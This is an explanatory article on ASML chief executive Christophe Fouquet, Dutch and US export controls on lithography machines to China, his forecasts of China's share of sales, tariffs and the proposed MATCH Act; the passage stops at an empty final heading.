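# ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet on export controls and sales to China since 2024

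## ASML's machines, export licences and the Dutch rule of September 2024

ASML, founded in 1984 and based in Veldhoven in the south of the Netherlands, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It is the only company that makes the kind of machine required for the most advanced chips. Its total net sales from machines, servicing and upgrades were €28.3 billion in 2024, according to its *Strategic report* for that year. Asia accounted for €22.4 billion of that.

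Christophe Fouquet became chief executive in April 2024, succeeding Peter Wennink and Martin van den Brink. The Dutch and US governments had already restricted much of what ASML could sell to China, and explaining those limits to investors and the public became part of his job. ASML mostly responded to the new rules of 2024 and early 2025 with written company statements rather than remarks by Fouquet himself.

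### How the machines differ

Light in a lithography machine first hits a reticle, a plate that carries the blueprint of one layer of a chip. Lenses or mirrors then focus the patterned light onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A chip has many layers, so the wafer goes through this again and again. How fine a pattern the machine can print follows from a formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

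smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather and focus light. The factor k1 reflects gains chipmakers can make in the process, for instance with better reticles and illumination. To print smaller features, an engineer can shorten the wavelength, raise the numerical aperture or lower k1.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use light with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, which is close to X-rays. The most capable DUV machines are immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light and keep a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture, which cannot exceed 1 in air. Immersion DUV has been the main object of dispute since 2023 and is the target of the MATCH Act, a 2026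 US bill that would press allies to stop selling and servicing these machines in China.

The dispute exists because chipmakers can use an immersion machine to make much finer patterns than it can print in a single pass. If the lines on a chip need to be closer together than one pass allows, the chipmaker prints every second line, then sends the wafer through again to print the lines in between. This technique, called multipatterning, takes more machine time. Each pass must also align almost exactly with the previous one, because a small misalignment can spoil the chip, so the yield, or share of working chips, tends to fall as the number of passes grows.

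The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made advanced chips this way, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The same article reports that Fouquet told an audience in New York on 4 September 2024 that Chinese firms would be able to make 7-, 5- and eventually 3-nanometre chips with DUV machines, which is beyond the limits Washington had set. He added that yields would keep getting worse, so making the chips would show engineering skill but make no economic sense. The poor economics matter a lot to a company selling phones, but less to a government that wants a modest number of chips for its military and will pay for the waste. Both the Dutch and US governments give military use as the reason for their controls.

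### From EUV to the middle of the range

The Dutch government restricted ASML's EUV machines first. ASML needs an export licence (government permission, decided case by case) to ship them, and the government has granted none for China since 2019. Reuters reported that the government, under US pressure, has never let ASML ship one to a Chinese customer.

Immersion DUV followed in 2023. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, announced a national licence requirement in March and published it on 30 June, to take effect on 1 September. She said the government had acted "on national security grounds", in the words of the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The legal text is in the Dutch Government Gazette, as Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*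 (2023). It does not list ASML's machines by name. For DUV, it sets three technical conditions, and a machine needs a licence if it meets all of them:

- Its light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more.
- It can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, calculated with the Rayleigh formula and a fixed factor of 0.25.
- Its "dedicated chuck overlay" is 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern with one that it has already printed on the wafer.

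The second condition picks out immersion machines, because a feature size of 45 nanometres with 193-nanometre light takes a numerical aperture of about 1.07, which no machine reaches in air. The third condition separates the better immersion machines from the rest by the property on which multipatterning depends. In ASML's catalogue, the NXT:2000i and its successors needed a Dutch licence, and earlier models did not.

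A licence requirement still allows sales, but the government can withdraw a licence it has granted. ASML had a licence to ship two of its newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, in 2023. Around the end of that year, the Dutch government partly revoked it, which affected "a small number of customers in China", according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

By then the United States had acted alone to restrict the next, less advanced tier of machines. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended its rules to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. These include ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i, which Reuters places "approximately in the middle" of the company's range.

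The US can regulate machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands because they contain American parts. It ordinarily does not restrict foreign-made goods bound for China if controlled American components make up 25% or less of their value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) cut that allowance to zero for ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines if the buyer meant to use them for advanced chips, roughly those of the 14- to 16-nanometre generation and better. This provision did not cover plants making only mature chips, the older types used in cars and appliances. ASML said in its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that it understood the new rules to apply to a limited number of Chinese factories.

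The arrangement annoyed people in the Netherlands. Reuters reported that members of the Dutch parliament asked what it meant for the country's sovereignty, and that ASML had trouble keeping up with two licensing systems at once.

### The rule of September 2024

The US rule's zero allowance, section 734.4(a)(3) of the US export regulations, does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that Japan had already listed such equipment in July 2023. The bureau reasoned that the US does not need to add a control if another country keeps an equivalent one.

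Reinette Klever, who had succeeded Schreinemacher as trade minister, chose that option. On 6 September 2024 the Government Gazette published her amendment to the Dutch order, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). Its new entry covers immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, the same range as in the US rule, together with their software and technology. The amendment took effect the next day. From then on the US exception applied to shipments from the Netherlands, and ASML had to ask the Dutch government instead of the US government for permission to export the 1970i and 1980i.

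The same technical category thus ended up with a different licensing authority, while nothing changed for the machines above and below it:

| Machines | Overlay | Licence before 7 September 2024 | Licence from 7 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | not the test | Dutch | Dutch |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV | 1.50 nm or less | Dutch | Dutch |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | above 1.50, up to 2.40 nm | US, if for advanced chips | Dutch, for any export outside the EU |
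| DUV without immersion | not the test | none under these rules | none under these rules |

*The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) states that Dutch officials assess each application on its merits, so the new requirement is not a ban. It applies to every destination outside the EU and does not single out China. Licences already issued by the Dutch government stayed valid until they expired. Klever's ministry expected nine applications at the start and five a year after that, compared with 24 and then 20 for the original 2023 rule. One licence can cover more than one machine, so these small numbers are a poor guide to how many machines were affected.

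Klever and ASML described the rule very differently. "I've made this decision for reasons of security," Klever said, pointing to technological advances that had raised the risks of exporting this equipment, "especially in the current geopolitical context". The explanatory note to her order specifies that machines in the new band can also help make chips that contribute crucially to some advanced military applications. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML called the rule "a technical change" that would harmonise how governments issue licences, and mentioned none of these security concerns. The company expected no effect on its financial outlook for 2024 or on its longer-term scenarios.

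Both descriptions are accurate because they compare the new rule with different things. Klever was comparing it with earlier Dutch law, which had let the 1970i and 1980i leave the country without a Dutch licence, so she had widened the controls. ASML was comparing it with all the rules the company already faced, including American ones. It had been complying with the US restrictions on these machines (Export Compliance Daily, 2024), so the sales most likely to trouble either government already required a licence. The rule changed who decides on licences much more than what ASML could sell.

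"Technical" understates the change. The Dutch requirement is wider on paper than the American one, which applied only to machines for advanced chips. It covers the machine whatever the buyer plans to do with it. A 1980i for a Chinese factory making car chips did not fall under the zero allowance, but since September 2024 it has needed a Dutch licence. In forecasting no impact, ASML therefore assumed that Dutch officials would keep approving such sales.

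The Dutch government can now grant or refuse these licences by its own judgment. But the US set aside its own claim to control the machines only because they are on the Dutch list. If a later minister took them off, that claim would come back into force, so it would be a stretch to say that the Netherlands won the power to drop the control.

Fouquet criticised the policy more openly than the company did in its statement. Two days before the rule appeared, he called the US-led campaign increasingly "economically motivated". According to ASML, Japan brought its regulations into line with the American and Dutch ones on 8 September.

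### Measuring equipment and software

The alignment lasted only until 2 December 2024, when the US government issued further restrictions. It added metrology equipment (machines that measure and inspect the patterns on a wafer) and software to the list of restricted technologies, and named more factories, mainly in China. Fortune (2024) reported that the restrictions affected 140 companies, including top Chinese chip firms.

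In its first response that day, ASML (2024) said it was still assessing the rules but did not expect them to change its long-term scenarios, because it bases those on worldwide demand for wafers and not on where they are made. That is a reasonable way to forecast over ten years, assuming that production lost in China moves elsewhere, but it gives little reassurance about any particular year. Within hours, ASML issued a fuller statement saying that it expected no direct material impact in 2024 and that the effect in 2025 would stay within the guidance it had given in October, which already assumed that China would account for around 20% of total net sales.

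One reason for the calm was that the new US curbs exempted ASML. Van Gerven (2024) noted in *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown* that this could change if the Dutch government adopted the same rules. ASML acknowledged that its exports of high-end DUV machines would then be affected, but it still expected no damage to its results. The Dutch government said that it shared American security concerns and was studying the new rules, according to Sterling (2024) in *ASML not changing guidance after new US crackdown on China chip exports*.

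It studied them for six weeks. On 15 January 2025 Klever published a further extension of the Dutch list, which took effect on 1 April. *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025) requires licences for several things that ASML sells alongside its lithography machines, including certain systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers and certain systems that measure overlay to within half a nanometre. It also covers computational lithography software for DUV, which predicts how a pattern will print and corrects the design in advance, and equipment that raises the output of an already controlled immersion machine by as little as 1%.

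These items are best explained as a response to multipatterning. A chipmaker that runs a wafer through the same machine several times needs to catch errors between passes and process as many wafers per hour as possible. The 21-nanometre threshold also covers equipment for less advanced production. At leading-edge factories, the concern is defects below 10 nanometres, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*.

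In January, ASML said it expected no impact beyond the guidance it had given in December, Reuters reported. As in September, the Dutch rule followed an American one, which ASML had already included in its forecast.

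## Fouquet's forecasts of China's share of sales, and the results

ASML was calm about the export rules of late 2024 partly because it forecast that China would account for around 20% of its total net sales in 2025. After the year ended, news reports put China's share at 33%. The forecast was too low, but by less than those numbers suggest, because they are percentages of different totals.

### Two ways of counting

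ASML's quarterly results give China's share as a percentage of net system sales, which cover only machines. Its forecasts usually refer to total net sales, which also include servicing and upgrades, so the same amount of Chinese business makes up a smaller percentage.

In 2025 total net sales were €32.67 billion. Machines made up 74.9% of that, or about €24.5 billion, and ASML put servicing and upgrades at €8.2 billion. China's 33% of net system sales therefore came to about €8.1 billion, or about 25% of total net sales. China's actual share of total net sales must be higher, because this calculation leaves out what Chinese factories pay ASML for servicing and upgrades.

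Figures for 2024 give a rough idea of how much higher. China accounted for 41% of net system sales that year, or about €8.9 billion. A machine-written summary attached to *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, puts China's share of revenue that year at 36%. If revenue means total net sales, China brought in about €10.2 billion, including €1.3 billion from servicing and upgrades. A similar amount from servicing and upgrades in 2025 would put China's share of total net sales at around 29%.

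The table below sets out the results, with each percentage also converted into euros. The amounts for China are approximate and cover machines only.

| Period | China's share of net system sales | Net system sales, all countries | Machines sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 49% | €8.7 billion | €4.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 47% | €5.9 billion | €2.8 billion |
| **All of 2024** | 41% | €21.8 billion | €8.9 billion |
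| Second quarter of 2025 | 27% | €5.6 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% | €5.6 billion | €2.3 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36% | €7.6 billion | €2.7 billion |
| **All of 2025** | 33% | €24.5 billion | €8.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | €6.3 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | €6.6 billion | €0.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% | €8.4 billion | €1.9 billion |

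Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), on a Chinese business news site, mixes up the two measures when reporting the latest figure. It says China contributed 23% in the third quarter of 2026, or about €2.7 billion, which is 23% of the quarter's total net sales of €11.66 billion. But ASML's published regional percentages are for machines, and 23% of net system sales is only about €1.9 billion.

### The forecasts for 2025

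The forecast of 20% dates from October 2024, when ASML published its third-quarter results earlier than planned. On 15 October, a technical error put information about the quarter on part of its website, and ASML then published the full results the same day, according to its *Statement relating to early publication of our Q3 results* (2024). Its share price fell sharply.

China was only part of the bad news. ASML also gave a new outlook for its 2025 sales and reported just €2.6 billion of new orders for the quarter. (ASML (2025) later reported €7.1 billion for the next one.) Because investors got all this news at once, nobody can say how much of the fall in the share price was due to China.

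Comparing the 20% forecast for China with the 47% in the same results overstates the expected decline, because the 47% was a share of net system sales rather than total net sales. China's €2.8 billion of system purchases, not counting servicing, made up about 37% of the quarter's total net sales. The forecast therefore implied that China's share would fall by a little under half, rather than by more than half. The decline also began sooner than the annual figure for 2024 suggests. The shares for the first three quarters and the full year imply that China accounted for only about a quarter of machine sales in the last three months of 2024.

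ASML repeated its 20% forecast in December, in its response to the new US rule, but had raised it to about 25% by July 2025. Caixin wrote that the final figure of 33% exceeded the July forecast. However, the magazine's own summary describes that forecast as a share of total revenue, and China's share of total revenue was at least 25% and perhaps 29%. If the summary is correct, the July forecast was about right or a few points too low, rather than eight points too low.

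ASML's original forecast that China would account for 20% of total net sales was too low. Machine sales to China alone made up 25% of the total, and servicing revenue adds to that share. Chinese customers spent at least €1.6 billion more than the €6.5 billion that would have equaled 20% of the year's sales.

### Fouquet's warning about 2026

Most of the percentages came from the company or its finance chief, Roger Dassen. Fouquet gave no percentage in his best-known forecast. In ASML's third-quarter results, published in October 2025 (ASML, 2025), he said he expected Chinese demand, "and therefore our China total net sales in 2026, to decline significantly" compared with 2024 and 2025. He also said he did not expect ASML's total net sales to fall below their 2025 level.

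His warning came after a quarter in which China was ASML's biggest market, with 42% of net system sales, up from 27% the quarter before, The Edge Singapore reported. Total system sales were almost the same in both quarters, so ASML's sales to China rose by about €0.8 billion. This time investors were pleased with the results, according to *Lithography systems*, a report by the German technology news site Heise, although its headline was about collapsing Chinese revenue.

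Dassen gave a figure for the forecast in January 2026, when he said in ASML's results video that China accounted for around 20% of the backlog (orders the company had yet to fill) "and therefore 20% of our revenue". In July he again put China at 20% of total net sales, and ASML gave the same figure in October, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

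| Date | Speaker | Forecast | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | ASML | About 20% for 2025 | Share of total net sales | At least 25%, perhaps 29% |
| July 2025 | ASML | About 25% for 2025 | Share of revenue, according to Caixin | At least 25%, perhaps 29% |
| October 2025 | Fouquet | A significant decline in 2026 | Total net sales in China, in euros | Machine sales down by about a quarter in the first nine months |
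| January 2026, repeated in July and October | Dassen, then ASML | About 20% for 2026 | Share of total net sales | At least 14% in the first nine months, before servicing |

In January, the forecasts by Fouquet and Dassen amounted to the same prediction. ASML then expected total net sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for 2026, and 20% of that is €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion. Sales to China were at least €8.1 billion in 2025, and probably more than €9 billion with servicing, so this would have been a significant decline.

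ASML then raised its outlook for the whole company but kept China's expected share at 20%. In ASML's (2026) July video, Dassen pointed out that the percentage now applied to a higher base, so the Chinese market was "moving in sync" with the rest of the world. By October the company expected total net sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, and 20% of that is about €8.9 billion. On the rough estimate above, this would be some 5% less than China spent in 2025 and 13% less than in 2024. It is hard to call a 5% drop a significant decline, so if Dassen's percentage turns out to be right, Fouquet's forecast will have been too pessimistic about the value of sales to China.

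Chinese customers bought about €4 billion of machines from ASML in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about €5.3 billion in the same months of 2025. If they also spend €2 billion on servicing and upgrades over the year, ASML would have to sell them another €2.9 billion of machines in the fourth quarter for sales to China to reach €8.9 billion. That is roughly 26% of the machine sales ASML expects in that quarter, a larger share than in any quarter of 2026 so far but well below the 36% of late 2025.

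ASML seems to have prepared for a weaker year. Fouquet said in ASML's (2025) October video that developments in China would "most probably lower the business in DUV". In April 2026, in a video from ASML (2026), Dassen said output of immersion machines had started slowly because during 2025 the company had expected much lower demand. "That has now reversed itself," he said. He did not mention China when explaining this, and memory and logic customers elsewhere were also ordering more of these machines. By July, Fouquet expected ASML to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, roughly as many as the year before.

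### Why the share rose and fell

Fouquet has said little about why Chinese sales were so high. On the October 2025 earnings call he said that business in China over the previous two or three years "was very high" and would return to a "more reasonable" level, according to Caixin's *ASML Warns Two-Year China Sales Surge Is Coming to an End* (2025). Dassen likewise called the expected decline a normalisation, which also doesn't explain why sales had been above normal.

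Caixin attributes the surge to a backlog. ASML had more orders than it could fill in earlier years, and Chinese customers had to wait. When it caught up, it delivered several years' worth of Chinese orders in a short time. China's share of sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to the magazine.

ASML's accounts fit this explanation. The company sold €21.9 billion of machines in 2023 but took €20 billion of new orders. In 2024 it sold €21.8 billion and took €18.9 billion. Over the two years, sales exceeded new orders by almost €5 billion as ASML worked through its backlog. The accounts do not show how many of the old orders were Chinese. The explanation also accounts for why ASML expected the surge to end, since it would last only until the backlog was delivered.

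Chinese chipmakers may also have bought early because they feared new export controls. The timing fits this explanation too, since the jump in the third quarter of 2023 came just as the Dutch licence requirement for immersion machines took effect. A chipmaker with an order already waiting had good reason to want its machine before the deadline, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. Dassen rejected stockpiling as the reason for the expected fall in 2026, according to GuruFocus' short item for investors, *ASML beats order estimates but warns of sharp China slowdown*.

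The sales figures for 2026 give him some support. Factories with a large stock of unused machines should buy few new ones for a long time. Machine sales to China fell to about €0.9 billion in the second quarter, but they doubled in the third. Dassen said in July that the extra Chinese demand came mainly from companies making logic chips, which process data, for their home market. That suggests real production plans, although it doesn't rule out a second round of early buying, this time ahead of the MATCH Act.

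Caixin's summary cites US restrictions as a reason for the lower share in 2026, but neither Fouquet nor Dassen gave that reason in the results videos of October 2025 and January 2026. New restrictions also don't explain the quarterly figures well, because a rule that stays in force for years cannot by itself make China's share rise by 15 percentage points in three months and then fall by more than half within half a year.

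The controls have a larger effect by keeping EUV machines out of China, so China can buy only from the rest of the product range. Sales of those other machines were €3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to AllMind's *Q3 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*, and China bought about two thirds of them. The backlog at the end of that year was €38.8 billion, of which €25.5 billion was for EUV. If 20% of the total was Chinese, as Dassen said, then China accounted for a similar share of the non-EUV backlog, nearly 60%.

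The AI boom has raised demand for EUV machines most of all. Fouquet expects ASML's EUV revenue to grow by about 45% in 2026. Each additional EUV machine sold raises ASML's total sales and so lowers China's share, even if Chinese customers buy as much as before.

ASML sold about €2.8 billion of machines to China in the third quarter of 2024 and €2.7 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, but China's share of net system sales fell from 47% to 36% because total machine sales grew from €5.9 billion to €7.6 billion. The same effect applies to whole years. Sales to China of €8.1 billion would be 25% of total net sales at their 2025 level, but only 18% if the total were €44.5 billion.

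In July 2026 Fouquet predicted that ASML's revenue from memory chipmakers would rise by 75% over the year, and its revenue from advanced logic foundries (factories that make processors for other companies) by about 25%. Much of that revenue comes from South Korea and Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea accounted for 43% of sales and Taiwan for 30%, while China's share fell five percentage points to 14%, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

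China's share reached that low point partly because sales elsewhere grew, but machine sales to China also fell, from about €2.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to €1.2 billion in the next quarter and €0.9 billion in the one after. *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, reports that China's share of system sales fell from 36% to 19% in the first of those drops. If China had still bought €2.7 billion of machines in the first quarter of 2026, its share would have been about 35%. The fall in its share at the start of 2026 therefore reflected a drop in deliveries to China, much as Fouquet had predicted.

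### Chinese demand in 2027

Fouquet sounded more optimistic in October 2026 than he had a year earlier. According to Zhang, Fouquet said on the third-quarter earnings call that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment remained strong and that continued factory building would support it in 2027 and beyond. Dassen had described similar domestic demand in July. Fouquet gave no percentage or euro amount, so his remark will be hard to test against results.

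Strong demand may also not raise China's share of sales. ASML has warned that its planned supply of machines will not fully meet customers' needs in 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI*, 2026). The company plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30% in 2027, but also by 30% for the main type of EUV machine, which China cannot buy. If output still falls short, some customers will have to wait. Chinese chipmakers were among those who waited the last time ASML had more orders than it could fill, and their share of sales was low until ASML caught up.

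## Tariffs and changes in US policy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Donald Trump imposed a 10% tariff on almost all imports into the United States, which gave ASML a second kind of trade barrier to plan for, alongside export controls. US tariffs add a tax to machines going to American factories, but a sale can still go ahead if buyer and seller agree on who pays it. The export controls in dispute apply to machines going to China and can forbid a sale entirely.

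### How tariffs could reach ASML

In ASML's (2025) results video that month, Dassen listed four ways in which tariffs could raise the company's costs directly:

- The US could tax complete machines that ASML ships to American chip factories.
- It could tax the parts and tools that ASML brings in to service machines there.
- It could tax what ASML imports for its own US manufacturing.
- Other countries could retaliate by taxing parts that ASML ships out of the US.

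ASML's parts cross the Atlantic several times, so the same part could be taxed more than once. Dassen suggested free trade zones between Europe and the US to limit the cost, according to Reuters' *ASML warns tariffs cloud outlook for 2025 and 2026* (2025).

Fouquet was more concerned that tariffs could indirectly reduce demand for chips, and eventually for the machines that make them, by slowing economic growth. He said this effect was "something that we don't know how to quantify yet" (Carter, 2025, *ASML maintains 2025 forecast but CEO warns of increased macroeconomic uncertainty*).

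ASML is usually the importer, so customs would bill it first, but Dassen told analysts on ASML's (2025) earnings call that the next company in the chain should bear the "lion's share" of the tariff. For a machine delivered to an American factory, that company is the chipmaker. ASML's main type of EUV machine sold for an average of €227 million that quarter, so a 10% tariff would add almost €23 million. Chipmakers have no other supplier of EUV machines, which puts ASML in a strong position to pass the cost on.

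A Citi analyst pointed out on the call that the US was encouraging companies to build chip factories at home while threatening to tax the equipment they needed, even though it has no lithography industry to protect. Dassen thought this might be why the US government had just exempted many of the industry's products while it reviewed the sector.

Two later decisions left chipmaking equipment in a fairly favourable but unsettled position. The EU and the US reached a trade deal in July 2025, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen named semiconductor equipment among the goods on which neither side would charge tariffs. The joint statement of August did not list it as exempt, but capped US tariffs on European semiconductors at 15%. In January 2026, the US inquiry into chips and chipmaking equipment led to a first tariff of 25% on a narrow group of advanced AI chips. It did not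 cover lithography machines, but Trump kept open the option of broader tariffs.

### The outlook for total sales

Fouquet gave a mild first warning on 16 April 2025, saying that the tariff announcements had "increased uncertainty in the macro environment", but he kept the forecast for 2025 and still expected growth in 2026. ASML's share price fell that morning, mainly because new orders of €3.9 billion were well below analysts' expectations. Dassen told analysts not to attribute the low orders to tariffs, since large customers tend to order in bursts.

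By July Fouquet was less confident. He said in ASML's (2025) second-quarter results that the company was still preparing for growth in 2026 but "cannot confirm it at this stage". He blamed macroeconomic and geopolitical developments, and in the accompanying video he said these included tariffs. ASML's shares fell by as much as 8%, according to Quartz's *Chipmaking giant ASML says it can't be certain of growth in 2026*.

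So far, the direct cost of tariffs had been small. In April ASML had given an unusually wide forecast for its second-quarter gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs), 50% to 53%, because it did not know what tariffs would cost. The actual margin was 53.7%. In ASML's (2025) July video, one of the reasons Dassen gave for the good result was that tariffs had been "a bit less negative" than expected. The doubt about 2026 was therefore more about what customers would order than about the direct cost of tariffs.

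In October 2025, Fouquet expected 2026 sales to at least match those of 2025. He said in ASML's (2025) video that good news had reduced some of the uncertainty, citing continued investment in AI, which was also reaching more of ASML's customers, and chipmakers' growing use of EUV. He did not mention the trade deal.

| Date | Outlook for 2025 | Outlook for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | €30 billion to €35 billion | Growth |
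| July 2025 | About 15% growth | Preparing for growth, unable to confirm it |
| October 2025 | About €32.5 billion | Not below 2025 |
| January 2026 | €32.7 billion (result) | €34 billion to €39 billion |
| April 2026 | | €36 billion to €40 billion |
| July 2026 | | €43 billion to €45 billion |
| October 2026 | | €44 billion to €45 billion |

The midpoint of the latest range is 36% above the 2025 result. In hindsight, Fouquet was too cautious in July 2025, although he never forecast a decline. The biggest increase came a year later, and in ASML's (2026) July video he attributed it to customers speeding up their plans and to ASML's ability to build and install more machines.

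### The reversal on AI chips

US policy on selling chips to China also changed in 2025, which affected ASML indirectly. In April the US government restricted exports of some AI chips by the American designer Nvidia, which took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. In July Nvidia said it had the government's assurance that it could sell some of the blocked chips, and its rival AMD made a similar announcement. Afanasieva reports in *ASML CFO says easing China AI chip controls would boost demand* that the administration had earlier said the issue was not up for debate.

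Dassen said that lifting the restrictions would be "positive for chip demand". Nvidia designs its chips but has them made by companies such as Taiwan's TSMC, which uses ASML's EUV machines. If Nvidia can sell more chips in China, TSMC has more reason to expand, and ASML may sell more machines in Taiwan. ASML can benefit from Chinese demand for AI this way without shipping anything to China. Dassen made the remark on the same day that ASML declined to confirm growth for 2026, so he evidently did not think the reversal made that growth certain.

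### The EUV allegation of June 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that an EUV machine might be operating in China. This was far more serious than the disputes over DUV machines, because ASML has never had a licence to ship an EUV machine to China.

ASML denied a US accusation that one of its advanced machines had reached China. "ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China," the company said, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. It said it had not shipped any parts or equipment "specially designed" for one either. The company argued that anyone could hardly move such a machine in secret, since it is about the size of a school bus and weighs about 180 tonnes. It also needs constant servicing, so a buyer would struggle to run one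 without ASML knowing.

These are good reasons to doubt that a complete, working machine is in China. Unnamed US officials also accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment and not acting in good faith. The same reasons are less useful against this second accusation, because components are much easier to move than a complete machine. The public has only ASML's word against that of the officials, who declined to show Bloomberg any evidence because the information was sensitive. The Commerce Department did not say whether it had proof.

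The Dutch foreign ministry said the Netherlands enforces its restrictions "very strictly", according to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026). The ministry did not say whether the allegation was true.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Congress was considering stricter rules while Lutnick was questioning whether ASML had followed the existing ones. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers on 2 April 2026. The sponsors include Republicans John Moolenaar and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

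The bill would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China and end servicing of machines already installed there, including software updates and spare parts. The Netherlands, Japan and other allies would have 150 days to align their rules. According to the bill's Senate sponsors, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on machines from any country that missed the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The legal basis would again be the American technology inside the machines.

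This would undo much of the September 2024 arrangement, under which the US left the licensing of ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines to the Dutch government. The US would accept Dutch licensing only if Dutch officials made the same decisions as US officials.

The servicing ban may matter more than the sales ban. More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories, and a sales ban would not affect them. Chinese memory chipmakers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), although Dassen had rejected stockpiling as an explanation for the expected fall in Chinese orders. The same article estimates that yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

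### How much ASML could lose

IO+ reports that up to $9 billion (around €8 billion) of ASML's sales in China is at risk, which is most of a year's business there. ASML earned €27 billion in China from machines and maintenance over three years, according to a calculation by the Dutch broadcaster NOS cited in NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

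The $9 billion is best read as an upper limit. ASML also sells China non-immersion DUV machines, and some of those sales might continue. That would depend on the buyer, because the bill also puts restrictions on key Chinese chipmakers into law. Some of the immersion machines that China could no longer buy would probably go to other customers. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in October, in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, that demand is growing faster than ASML can expand. A ban would cost ASML less during a shortage than in a weak market.

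IO+ also reports that Dassen warned a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14% to 15%. On 2025 sales, that would be nearly €5 billion. Lost servicing alone cannot account for this, because the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, only about 3% to 4% of its 2025 sales. The percentage presumably also includes machines that Chinese customers could not or would not buy.

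### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of the *MATCH Act* say the current controls are easy to evade. Many controls apply only to named companies, so China can buy through front companies, according to FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group. A countrywide ban would remove that option. The group calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain." Chinese engineers have used these machines to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and supporters want to deny China the equipment to challenge American leadership in AI from 2027 onward. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) opens with a related military argument, that AI and other advanced computing are changing the balance of power.

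FDD Action also argues that the bill would put American toolmakers on an equal footing with their Dutch and Japanese competitors, which face less strict rules. This argument has little to do with lithography, where ASML has no American rival, but it is stronger for other chipmaking equipment.

Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, presents the bill as good for ASML too. He told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would "inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and eventually push ASML out of the market. But Dassen warned reporters in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, Zhang wrote.

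The Dutch government objects mainly to being coerced. "Export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction," Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said after talks in Washington in June. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that measures reaching across borders were "unacceptable between partners". The government prefers to keep deciding on licences itself, case by case, which leaves open whether it might tighten some of the same controls voluntarily.

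Other critics expect China to retaliate, for instance by limiting exports of critical raw materials. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break a contract to obey another country's sanctions. ASML has maintenance contracts in China, so China could punish it for obeying the US.

Critics also say it is inconsistent to restrict ASML while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China if it gives the US government a quarter of the proceeds. This criticism applies more to the Trump administration than to the bill's supporters in Congress, many of whom also want to restrict chip sales.

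### Where the bill stands

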